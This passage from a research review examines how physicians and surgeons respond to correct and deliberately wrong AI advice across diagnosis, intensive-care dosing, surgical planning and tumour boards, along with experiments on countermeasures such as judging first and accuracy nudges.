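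A physician could have caught this error from the findings alone, because drooping eyelids, weakness that varies over the day and the antibodies all fit myasthenia gravis much better than ALS. She could also have searched the vignette for the cited electromyogram and found none. Neither check requires knowledge of AI. However, an electromyogram is an important test when a doctor suspects ALS, so a hurried reader who sees one cited may assume that she overlooked it. In a hospital she would sometimes be right, because software connected to the patient's record may have processed a result that the doctor has not opened yet.

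In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received language model recommendations containing errors averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those who received accurate recommendations. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the single most likely diagnosis was 76.1% in the group whose recommendations contained errors and 90.5% in the group with accurate ones.

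These averages understate the effect on the altered vignettes because they include the three unaltered ones. If both groups did equally well on those three, the group with errors must have averaged about 62% on the rest, about 23 points below the other group. Consulting ChatGPT was also optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group did so. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

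But no group worked without AI, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong advice, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Suppose these physicians would have scored 70% unaided on the altered vignettes (an invented figure). Wrong advice would then have lowered their score by about 8 points, and the other 15 points of the 23-point gap would be the benefit they missed by not getting correct advice.

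The trial also cannot measure the effect of the training, because all the physicians had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have done much worse or just the same. The result shows that physicians remained susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of instruction, including practice in evaluating AI output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the Lahore group, tested a behavioural nudge with 72 AI-trained physicians.

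### Advice during a consultation

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied doctors who had to collect the patient's history themselves, whereas in the Lahore trial someone else had already collected it. Thirteen family physicians from Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose voices and answers came from the language model GPT-4o. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant transcribed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions while the physician was still talking. After each consultation, the physician submitted up to three diagnoses.

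With the assistant, at least one of the physician's diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The physician's first choice was correct in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations lasted about 35 seconds longer with the assistant.

The assistant also ran unseen in the background of the unassisted consultations, so the researchers could count how often physicians reached its wrong diagnosis on their own. They did so in 19 of the 47 consultations in which its main suggestion was wrong (40%). When the wrong suggestion was visible, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Without the background comparison, the researchers might have attributed all 29 matches to the assistant, although physicians would probably have made many of those mistakes anyway.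 The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from slightly below zero to 37, so the study suggests over-reliance but does not establish it.

The published counts also allow rough estimates of c (the physician's chance of being right when the AI is right) and r (the physician's chance of being right when the AI is wrong) in the formula for team accuracy.

| First diagnosis correct | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
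|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 47 of 73 (64%) | 14 of 47 (30%) |
| Suggestion visible | 73 of 89 (82%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |

*Derived from the counts in Cusacovich and colleagues, assuming that a correct diagnosis and a correct suggestion always matched.*

On these figures, the visible suggestions helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. The overall result was slightly positive because the suggestions were right in nearly two-thirds of consultations. The numbers in the right-hand column are small, and the researchers did not report this calculation.

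They reported that the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 on the easiest quarter. Part of this pattern may be an artefact, because they defined hard cases as those that unassisted physicians had got wrong. With only a few attempts at each case, some cases will look hard through bad luck, and the next physicians to try them will do better with or without AI.

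The setting also favoured the assistant. The researchers chose difficult cases, and the physicians could not consult any other reference source in either condition. GPT-4o simulated the patients and also ran part of the assistant, which may have made the patients' answers easier for the assistant to interpret than real patients' answers. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

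### Distrusting advice and accepting it

If clinicians could sense when advice was poor, a hospital might rely on their doubts. Choudhury and colleagues compared such doubts with behaviour in a pilot experiment on 59 nurses and 9 physicians, recruited through a paid online panel that did not independently verify their credentials. Participants accepted or rejected a language model's recommendation for each of 21 short vignettes. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it.

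Participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. Before learning which recommendations were correct, they gave the wrong ones ratings about 0.8 points lower on average. They still accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with 84% of the correct ones (568 of 680). The 112 correct recommendations counted as rejected include 26 for which participants did not record a decision within a time limit.

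Choudhury and colleagues did not test the link between trust and acceptance within individuals, so the averages do not show whether people accepted wrong recommendations despite feeling uneasy. Those who accepted a wrong recommendation may have trusted it fully, and the low ratings may have come from those who rejected it. The results do mean that a hospital cannot use a staff survey about trust to find out whether staff reject bad advice.

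Participants made these mistakes even though, after every vignette, they learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points for their decision. Clinics rarely provide this kind of feedback. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), a pilot with second-year medical students, found that the students could not reliably tell when the AI had helped them and when it had misled them.

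### When a doctor's review makes the result worse

The argument for letting AI work without a doctor rests largely on doctors' under-reliance on it. Much of the recent debate goes back to a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians with access to it scored 76%. The trial gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half the physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that this half spent 519 seconds per case and the others 565, a difference that was not statistically significant.

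The physicians may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions and never seen its best answer, or they may have seen that answer and kept their own. Better training in the use of chatbots might solve the first problem but not the second. The scores do not show which was more common. Goh and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians without it by 16 points, but the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30, because the estimate rested on a handful of vignettes.

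*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from medicine and other fields and found that combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) explains that, in these experiments, adding AI helped where people outperformed it, but adding a person lowered performance where the AI outperformed people.

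Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely combine the strengths of both fully. Clinicians did better when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time. In a Hindustan Times column, *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, the physician Rajiva Gupta reports that clinicians with AI scored seven percentage points higher than clinicians alone, but that fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinicians and the AI working separately. Most hospitals would be content with teams that do at least as well as unaided clinicians, but the doctor's review often did not improve on the AI's performance alone.

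Newer models make the second standard harder to meet. M3 Global Research summarises a 2026 paper in *Science* by Brodeur and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before it answers. The tests included information from the charts of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Across the clinical reasoning tasks, the model's responses included the correct diagnosis or a close equivalent about 80% of the time, more often than the clinicians' did. Gupta reports a similar result from a 2026 paper in *Nature* on MIRA, an autonomous system that worked through 311 cases in simulated health records. MIRA's diagnostic accuracy was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for the physicians.

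These figures compare AI alone with physicians alone, so they do not show what would happen if a physician reviewed MIRA's diagnoses. The formula for team accuracy shows what the physician would have to achieve. Review improves on the AI only if the errors it corrects outnumber the correct answers it spoils:

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − c)

When the AI's accuracy, p, is 0.878, a physician who changes 3% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones has to correct at least 22% of its wrong diagnoses to be as accurate as the AI alone. A physician who changes 10% of the correct diagnoses has to correct at least 72% of the wrong ones.

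In *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who steps in to correct it is likely to make care worse, Medical Economics reports. They attribute this to doctors' reluctance to follow algorithms, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skill that comes with relying on AI. They think autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030. Two of the four have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai Health and OpenAI.

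*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, however, describes research on written cases in which groups that combined human and AI diagnoses did best, because people and models tended to make different errors. This is compatible with the reviews. People and models that make different errors can correct each other, but someone or something still has to decide whose answer to take in each case, and a single doctor reading one confident recommendation has little basis for that decision.

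### From a vignette to a patient

Whether these results support using AI without supervision depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. One study that Emanuel and his co-authors cite used 377 complex cases. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of them, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. With scores that low, the internists were clearly not seeing typical patients, most of whom have common conditions that a competent physician recognises. The easiest cases in the Madrid simulation, where the assistant seemed to do slight harm, may be closer to routine work. In another study that Emanuel and his co-authors cite, an AI system did about four times as well as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians could not consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the study was a fair test of memory and reasoning but not of how doctors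 practise.

A vignette also contains the results of work that someone has already done. Its author has noticed the drooping eyelids, asked whether the weakness changes during the day, ordered the antibody test and left out most of what did not matter. A system that does well on the vignette may do much worse with a patient who says only that she feels tired. Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026) describes a study from Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Boston, that tested 21 language models on successive stages of a case. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis but weak at the open-ended reasoning that comes first. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* appears to describe the same study and reports that the cases came from the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference.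 The manual is public, so the models may have been trained on some of this material, which makes their weakness in the early stages more striking.

The emergency department study avoids part of this problem by using real charts. But nurses and doctors wrote those charts after seeing the patients, and their choice of what to record was already a diagnostic judgement. A model would have to work without that judgement if nobody had examined the patient.

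Scoring rules can widen or narrow the gap between people and AI. Under the Lahore trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned one point for each plausible diagnosis among three, one or two for supporting findings, opposing findings and next steps, and at most two for the final diagnosis. Goh and colleagues also scored differential diagnosis, supporting and opposing evidence, and next steps. A language model can write out all of these in seconds, while a tired doctor who knows the answer may leave half the form blank. A score of 92% on such a scale does not mean the model would diagnose 92% of patients correctly.

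A list of three possible diseases can reasonably be counted as correct if it includes the right one and the next step is a blood test that will tell them apart. This way of scoring is much less informative for deciding whether to operate, because a surgeon has to act on one diagnosis. Like plain accuracy, most of these scores also don't account for how serious an error is, so an AI that makes fewer mistakes than doctors but misses more heart attacks could score higher and still cause more deaths.

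Medical Economics notes that most of the studies behind the *JAMA* essay did not use reasoning models, and o1-preview dates from 2024. Current systems would probably score higher on the same vignettes, but a hospital could not learn from a higher score how the remaining errors are distributed or whether a doctor could find them.

No patient received treatment based on the answers in these comparisons. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated encounters. A correct diagnosis helps only if the patient can get the treatment, takes it and responds to it. In a 2026 Kenyan trial that Gupta mentions, AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure.

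## Experiments on treatment decisions in intensive care and surgery

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient. Doctors who agree that a patient has sepsis may give her different amounts of fluid, and nobody can find out afterwards how she would have done on the other dose. The right treatment also depends on the patient's health and preferences. Removing a tumour may be right for a fit woman of 60 but wrong for a frail woman of 85 with an identical scan, or for someone who would rather avoid months of recovery.

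A prediction of surgical risk does not settle whether to operate either, because the choice also depends on the risk of not operating. Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, give the example of a model that predicts a 20% chance of death around the time of an operation. A patient who has a 60% chance of dying within a year without surgery may well accept that risk, but a patient with a 5% chance probably should not. (The 60% and 5% are invented.) Leivaditis and colleagues worry that "high risk" will turn into "not a candidate" without anyone making this comparison. They also warn that predictions can be self-fulfilling. If staff treat a patient less intensively because the AI predicts she will die, her death will seem to confirm the prediction.

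The patient also has to consent. The ethics paper *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* argues that doctors must give patients the reasons for a recommended therapy, which is difficult when the recommendation comes from a system the doctor cannot inspect.

Researchers who study wrong treatment advice therefore need a way to define "wrong". A team at Imperial College London used doses so extreme that most specialists would object. A team in Spain invented a disease and a drug, so they knew exactly how well the drug worked.

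### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive care physicians to treat simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward. The ward had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose how much fluid to give and how much noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Far too much or too little of either can kill, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular patient. Even with identical information, the physicians' own prescriptions varied widely.

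Each physician saw six patients, for a total of 228 trials. For each one, they assessed the patient, chose doses for the next hour and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior). A screen then displayed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. The physicians could revise their doses, and finally said whether they would stop the AI's recommended doses if they were about to be given to the patient automatically.

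The researchers had written all the recommendations. Four of the six were safe and two were unsafe. The first was always safe so that physicians would begin with some trust in the system. One unsafe recommendation was to increase noradrenaline sharply in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already raised blood pressure. The researchers told the physicians that the AI had performed well on past records but that nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

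Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76) and 29% of the safe ones. They asked for a senior opinion on about 7 of the other 13 unsafe recommendations, and counting those requests as catching the error raises the share caught to 92%. Some of the requests were probably routine, because physicians wanted a senior opinion on 40% of patients before they saw any advice. At that rate, they would have asked for help with about 5 of the 13 anyway. Unsafe advice did increase requests overall, to 57%. But the 92% applies only where a senior colleague is available and also recognises the error.

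Junior physicians, who had worked in intensive care for less than five years, asked for help more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%). Once these requests are counted, the juniors caught about as many unsafe recommendations as the seniors.

Physicians in the simulation stopped 29% of safe recommendations. This would matter more in a hospital, where most advice from a good system would be safe. If, hypothetically, 1 recommendation in 100 were unsafe, physicians who behaved as they did in the simulation would stop about 35 safe recommendations for every unsafe one they caught. Stopping a safe dose is not necessarily a mistake, since the physician's own dose may be just as reasonable, but someone would have to settle each disagreement.

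Physicians could also stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After seeing the AI's prescription, they changed their own in 46% of trials. The weight they gave to the AI's advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, but the same weight can do more harm when the advice is extreme. Noradrenaline doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, although fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice. A physician may therefore refuse the AI's dose but prescribe a worse one than she first chose. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion, which would give a colleague the chance to reverse the change.

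### What the physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* that these physicians paid more attention to the AI's screen when its advice was unsafe. Their gaze rested on it an average of 962 times, compared with 704 when the advice was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself.

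The explanations on the screen included which measurements had most influenced the AI and how it predicted the dose would change the patient's risk of death. In theory, physicians could have used these to work out why the advice was wrong. They did not look at the explanations significantly more when the advice was unsafe, though 19 people were too few to rule out a real difference. Their ratings of how useful the explanations were were also unrelated to how much they had looked at them. Festor and colleagues also report that the physicians did not go back to the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice.

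They may not have needed to, because each physician had just chosen a dose and a recommendation far from it stood out at once. Noticing a less extreme error would have required the kind of search that these physicians did not make.

After one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Thirty-six of the 38 physicians kept their decision, but two junior physicians who had initially stopped the unsafe recommendation then accepted it. Two cases are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens, and a nurse whom the physician knew and trusted might be more persuasive than a researcher following a script.

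Real errors would probably be harder to catch. Festor and his co-authors acknowledge that their deliberately extreme doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. The physicians worked without time pressure and made only one decision for each patient. The researchers also asked them after every recommendation whether they would stop it, which would have reminded them that it could be wrong.

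### Errors that no single patient reveals

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, studied a kind of error that physicians could detect only by comparing many patients. They recruited self-described physicians through the online platform Prolific and analysed the answers of 105 in one experiment and 118 in another. Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients who had a fictitious disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

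The classification was wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In Experiment 1, it raised the recovery rate from 20% to 70%. In Experiment 2, 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
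|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Share of "high sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Average rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Average rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |

*Figures from Vinas and colleagues.*

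In Experiment 1, physicians withheld an effective drug from 44% of the patients whom the AI had classified as less sensitive to it. On average, they rated the drug's effectiveness almost exactly right for these patients but too high for the others. They rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability on average, after seeing 60 patients whose recoveries contradicted it. Neither this rating nor physicians' general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug.

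Following the AI also limited the evidence that physicians saw. In Experiment 2, a typical physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients, and about 16 of those recovered, which looks like success. To see that the drug did nothing, the physician had to compare them with the six or seven untreated patients, who recovered just as often. Physicians who gave the drug more often also rated it more highly. Surgeons who operated on nearly everyone an AI recommended for surgery would have the same difficulty, because they would see few similar patients without the operation.

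Some trust in the classification was reasonable in Experiment 1. A typical physician gave the drug to about 27 "high sensitivity" patients and 17 others. Even if both groups recovered at the same rate, these numbers were too small to rule out a true difference of 20 percentage points. The high ratings of a useless drug in Experiment 2 are harder to excuse. But the AI may not have caused all of that error, because people often credit a treatment when most patients recover anyway, and no group of physicians worked without the classification. The clearest evidence of the AI's effect is the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two patient groups.

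Vinas and colleagues accept that their results may reflect sensible deference as well as bias. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and these participants knew nothing else about the disease or the drug. The researchers also did not tell them whether anyone had validated the AI.

The physicians in the Imperial simulation rejected most of the bad advice, while those in the Spanish experiments largely followed it. One likely reason is the size of the errors. An intensive care physician can reject an extreme dose of noradrenaline after seeing one patient, because it contradicts what she already knows. She could detect a false label only from the recovery rates of whole groups, because a single "highly sensitive" patient who fails to recover may just have been unlucky.

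The order of events may also have mattered. The Imperial physicians, who knew the AI had not been tested prospectively, chose a dose before they saw its recommendation, whereas the participants in Spain's experiments saw the label before they decided. The two designs differ in so many ways that the results cannot show which difference mattered most. But they suggest that a physician who reliably stops a dangerous dose might never notice that a system slightly overstates a treatment's benefit for a whole group of patients.

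### Predictions and plans for surgery

There is very little evidence on what surgeons do when AI gives them wrong advice about whether to operate. To test this directly, researchers would give surgeons a patient's full record and a recommendation that experts agreed was wrong, then compare their decisions with those of surgeons who saw no recommendation. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest studies have examined predictions, operating plans, general opinions about surgery and ratings of an AI's written answers.

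Chen, Tong and Deng tested a prediction tool in a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Twelve surgical oncologists assessed the records of 166 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver, each record both with and without the tool, at least five weeks apart. They were better at predicting who would die within three years when they used the tool. Their AUC rose by 0.091 (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.181), so the true gain could be substantial or close to zero. They also took about half a minute less per patient and felt more confident. Junior and mid-level surgeons benefited most.

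The tool in this study predicts recurrence and death after surgeons remove the bowel tumour and the liver tumours in one operation, according to the trial's registration, Veeva's *A multi reader multi case controlled clinical trial*. The surgeons were not deciding whether to operate, and a prediction of this kind cannot show how the same patient would have done without surgery. An average gain in accuracy could also hide lower accuracy on the patients whom the tool misjudged, and greater confidence would be harmful in those cases.

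AI that helps plan operations is easier to test, because researchers can compare the plan with the patient's anatomy. Leivaditis and colleagues describe a study of software that builds a three-dimensional model of the lungs from scans. Ten thoracic surgeons planned operations for 140 patients, both with and without the software. It reduced errors in choosing the procedure by 35% and planning time by 25%.

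In a separate study of patients due to have part of a lung removed, surgeons using such models carried out the planned operation in 97.3% of segmentectomies, which remove a small section of lung, compared with 80.0% for surgeons using ordinary scans. Patients' results during and after surgery were otherwise similar. These tools help surgeons decide how much lung to remove and where to cut, but a patient's anatomy alone cannot show whether the operation is worth having.

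### Surgeons' opinions before and after seeing an AI's answers

Surgeons disagree about when advanced stomach cancer is resectable. They may be able to remove a tumour with no realistic chance of curing the patient. In *A Step Toward a Global Consensus on Gastric Cancer Resectability*, Gęca, Roviello and colleagues (2025) surveyed 58 surgeons around a 2024 conference in Siena. ChatGPT-4o answered the same questionnaire, and the researchers showed the surgeons its answers and told them they came from an AI. Forty-eight surgeons then completed the questionnaire again.

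Many answers moved towards the AI's, which were often more cautious. Support for less extensive surgery when a tumour had responded well to earlier drug treatment rose from 8.9% to 25.0%, a statistically significant change. The share of surgeons who wanted to inspect the pancreas during keyhole examination of the abdomen before treatment rose from 50.9% to 76.6%. The share who would restrict operations involving several organs to hospitals with proven low rates of complications and death rose from 60.3% to 77.1%, but this rise could be due to chance.

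The AI may not have caused all of these changes. Ten fewer surgeons answered the second time, and no comparison group repeated the questionnaire without seeing the AI's answers. With so many questions, a few significant changes could also appear by chance. If the surgeons did follow the AI, the survey cannot show whether its reasons persuaded them or they deferred to its authority, a possibility that Gęca and colleagues raise. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, and many questions had no agreed answer, so nobody can say whether the surgeons' opinions improved.

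Gęca's team also warns that surgeons who strictly follow the AI's recommendations could become too conservative. The AI could not account for a patient's frailty or motivation, or the skill of a particular hospital, and some borderline patients might miss an operation that could have cured them. A decision not to operate can also be irreversible, because the cancer may spread until surgery is no longer possible.

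In *Blinded two-phase evaluation of large language models in complex cardiac surgery*, Leon, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked surgeons to judge AI advice on fictional patients. Three senior heart surgeons wrote 15 complex cases with reference answers, and five language models answered the same cases. Five other senior surgeons marked each model's answers "yes" or "no" on ten criteria, including patient safety. They then read the reference answers and could change their marks.

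In the final marks, the models' answers met the patient safety criterion only 51% of the time on average. The best model, OpenAI's o1, met it 60% of the time. The average for understanding the case was 92%, so an answer can show a good grasp of the patient's condition and still contain unsafe advice. All five models are now old, and current ones might do better.

After reading the reference answers, the surgeons changed 7.57% of all marks from "yes" to "no" and 2.59% from "no" to "yes". Leon and colleagues conclude that surgeons mainly erred by accepting reasoning that sounded right but was wrong. However, the published averages imply that at least two-thirds of the original marks were "yes", so the surgeons had many more "yes" marks than "no" marks to change. By a rough calculation from those averages, they reversed 9% to 11% of their "yes" marks and 8% to 18% of their "no" marks. The changes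 are therefore weak evidence that the surgeons were too ready to accept the AI's answers.

The five senior surgeons also barely agreed with one another on whether the advice was sound. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 before they saw the reference answers and 0.13 afterwards. This makes it hard to say how often any of them accepted bad advice. They were also marking written answers and did not have to decide whether to operate.

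### What agreement with a tumour board means

Hospitals often plan cancer treatment at a tumour board, a meeting where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists discuss each patient. Researchers have tested language models by comparing the models' recommendations with boards' past decisions. *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making* (Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis, 2026) reviews such studies for bowel cancer. In the largest, which covered 1,423 cases, three models agreed with the board 62.5% to 65.4% of the time. In a study of 100 patients, ChatGPT-4 agreed fully with the board in 72.5% of discussions before treatment and 82.8% of those after it.

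These results show that a language model can often reproduce a board's usual decision from a written summary. They do not show that the decision was right, because a mistake that the model and the board share counts as agreement. Agreement can also be high when most patients receive the same treatment. If a board recommended surgery for 70% of patients, a program that always answered "operate" would agree with it 70% of the time. (The 70% is invented.)

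Disagreements can be more informative if someone checks which side was right. In the study of 100 patients, the researchers compared both recommendations with the German treatment guideline. ChatGPT-4 and the board clearly disagreed about 17 patients before treatment, and the board had followed the guideline for 16 of them. In BJS Academy's *Large-language models already match 80 percent of MDT decisions*, the researchers report that nearly all the disagreements concerned frail, elderly patients, and they describe frailty and patients' preferences as the model's blind spots. A model can therefore agree with the board about most patients and still give poor advice for those whom surgery is most likely to harm. The guideline is not a perfect standard for these patients, since a frail person may have good reasons to choose a treatment it does not recommend.

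A model's recommendation may also match the board's because the model's input already includes the most important part of the answer. Nikitaras and colleagues describe a study of 30 patients whose bowel cancer had spread to the liver. Agreement rose from 66.7% to 93.3% when the researchers added to the input whether surgeons might be able to remove the liver tumours. That judgement, which the model had not made itself, is a large part of deciding whether to operate.

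Most of these studies compare two sets of recommendations after the event, so they cannot show how a board would respond to wrong advice. Nikitaras and his co-authors mention one study, covering several types of cancer, in which boards used a language model during their meetings. Its input refined 10.3% of the final recommendations and replaced 3.4%. These percentages don't show whether a replaced recommendation was a board's mistake that the model corrected or a model's mistake that the board adopted.

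## Experiments on reducing over-reliance

A countermeasure against over-reliance should make clinicians reject wrong AI advice more often (r in the formula for team accuracy) while they accept correct advice almost as often as before (c). Many experiments on countermeasures report only an overall score, which can rise because clinicians reject more wrong advice or because they accept more correct advice.

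In Jabbour's 2023 experiment, biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about eleven percentage points. Explaining the AI's advice is a commonly proposed remedy, but the image explanations tested there recovered only about two of those points. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Other countermeasures change when clinicians see the advice, what appears beside it, or whether they see it at all.

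### Judging before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians think for themselves, usually by having them record a judgement before they see the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or pause to consider an alternative diagnosis. A doctor who has already committed to an answer has looked for evidence herself and can see at once when the AI disagrees. In earlier experiments, such procedures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but users often found the most effective ones frustrating.

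In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing helps when an AI is getting worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced doctors. All the participants read that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation. But the researchers had set its verdicts to be right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

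Half of the participants saw the AI's classification before they heard each recording. The other half listened first, recorded their own classification and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Participants did worse than the AI while it was reliable. Once it began to fail, they did better than the AI, but worse than those who listened first had done before seeing the AI's classification.

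In the last block, those who judged first scored 52% and those who saw the AI first scored 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite, though with 24 people in each group the gap may be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published spread of scores, runs from 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

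In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with an image of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so they cannot say for certain whether the false verdicts or the mismatch had more effect. However, the judge-first group first classified the same mismatched recordings without the AI, and was not significantly less accurate than in earlier blocks. Its accuracy dropped only after participants saw the AI's verdicts, which means that people who had been right changed their answers. The mismatch may still have made them less sure of what they had heard and more willing to accept the AI's verdicts.

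Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI was getting worse, and when the researchers asked about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed a decline. Yet the decline should have been easy to see, at least for those who judged first. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor working alone is right about 80% of the sounds and that her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with it on two or three sounds in the first block and on eight in the last.

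The participants seem to have doubted themselves instead. In the judge-first group, confidence in the unaided answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although the answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth. The accuracy figure they had read may explain why. When a doctor and an AI disagree about whether a sound is normal, exactly one of them is right. With a doctor who is right 80% of the time and an AI that is right 96% of the time, the two kinds of disagreement have these probabilities:

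AI right and doctor wrong = 0.96 × 0.20 = 0.192

doctor right and AI wrong = 0.04 × 0.80 = 0.032

If the AI were 96% accurate, it would be right in six of every seven disagreements, so a doctor who believed that figure should usually defer to it. But once the AI's true accuracy had dropped to 60%, only the AI would be right in 12% of cases and only the doctor in 32%, so the doctor would be right in nearly three of every four disagreements. Judging first showed participants that they disagreed with the AI, but the only information they had for settling the disagreement was out of date. A hospital that introduces cognitive forcing would therefore also need to give its staff a current figure for the AI's accuracy on its own patients.

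Other experiments on cognitive forcing have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that three versions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The failure was clearest among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people forcing is meant to help.

Doctors who form their own opinion first can also hold on to it too firmly. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an online experiment with dermatologists. When their own decision was right and the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their decision in 487 of 569 cases (86%). But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). The advice therefore led to 139 corrections and 82 new errors, a net gain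 of only 57 correct decisions when 1,384 errors could have been corrected.

### Accuracy reminders and warning colours

If doctors cannot tell when they are right to disagree with an AI, software could give them a hint. The Lahore group tested this idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026. All 72 physicians had trained in using AI, like those in the group's first trial. They worked through six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which included clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted.

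Half of the physicians received a nudge, a change to the display that influences a choice without restricting it. It was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating for the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

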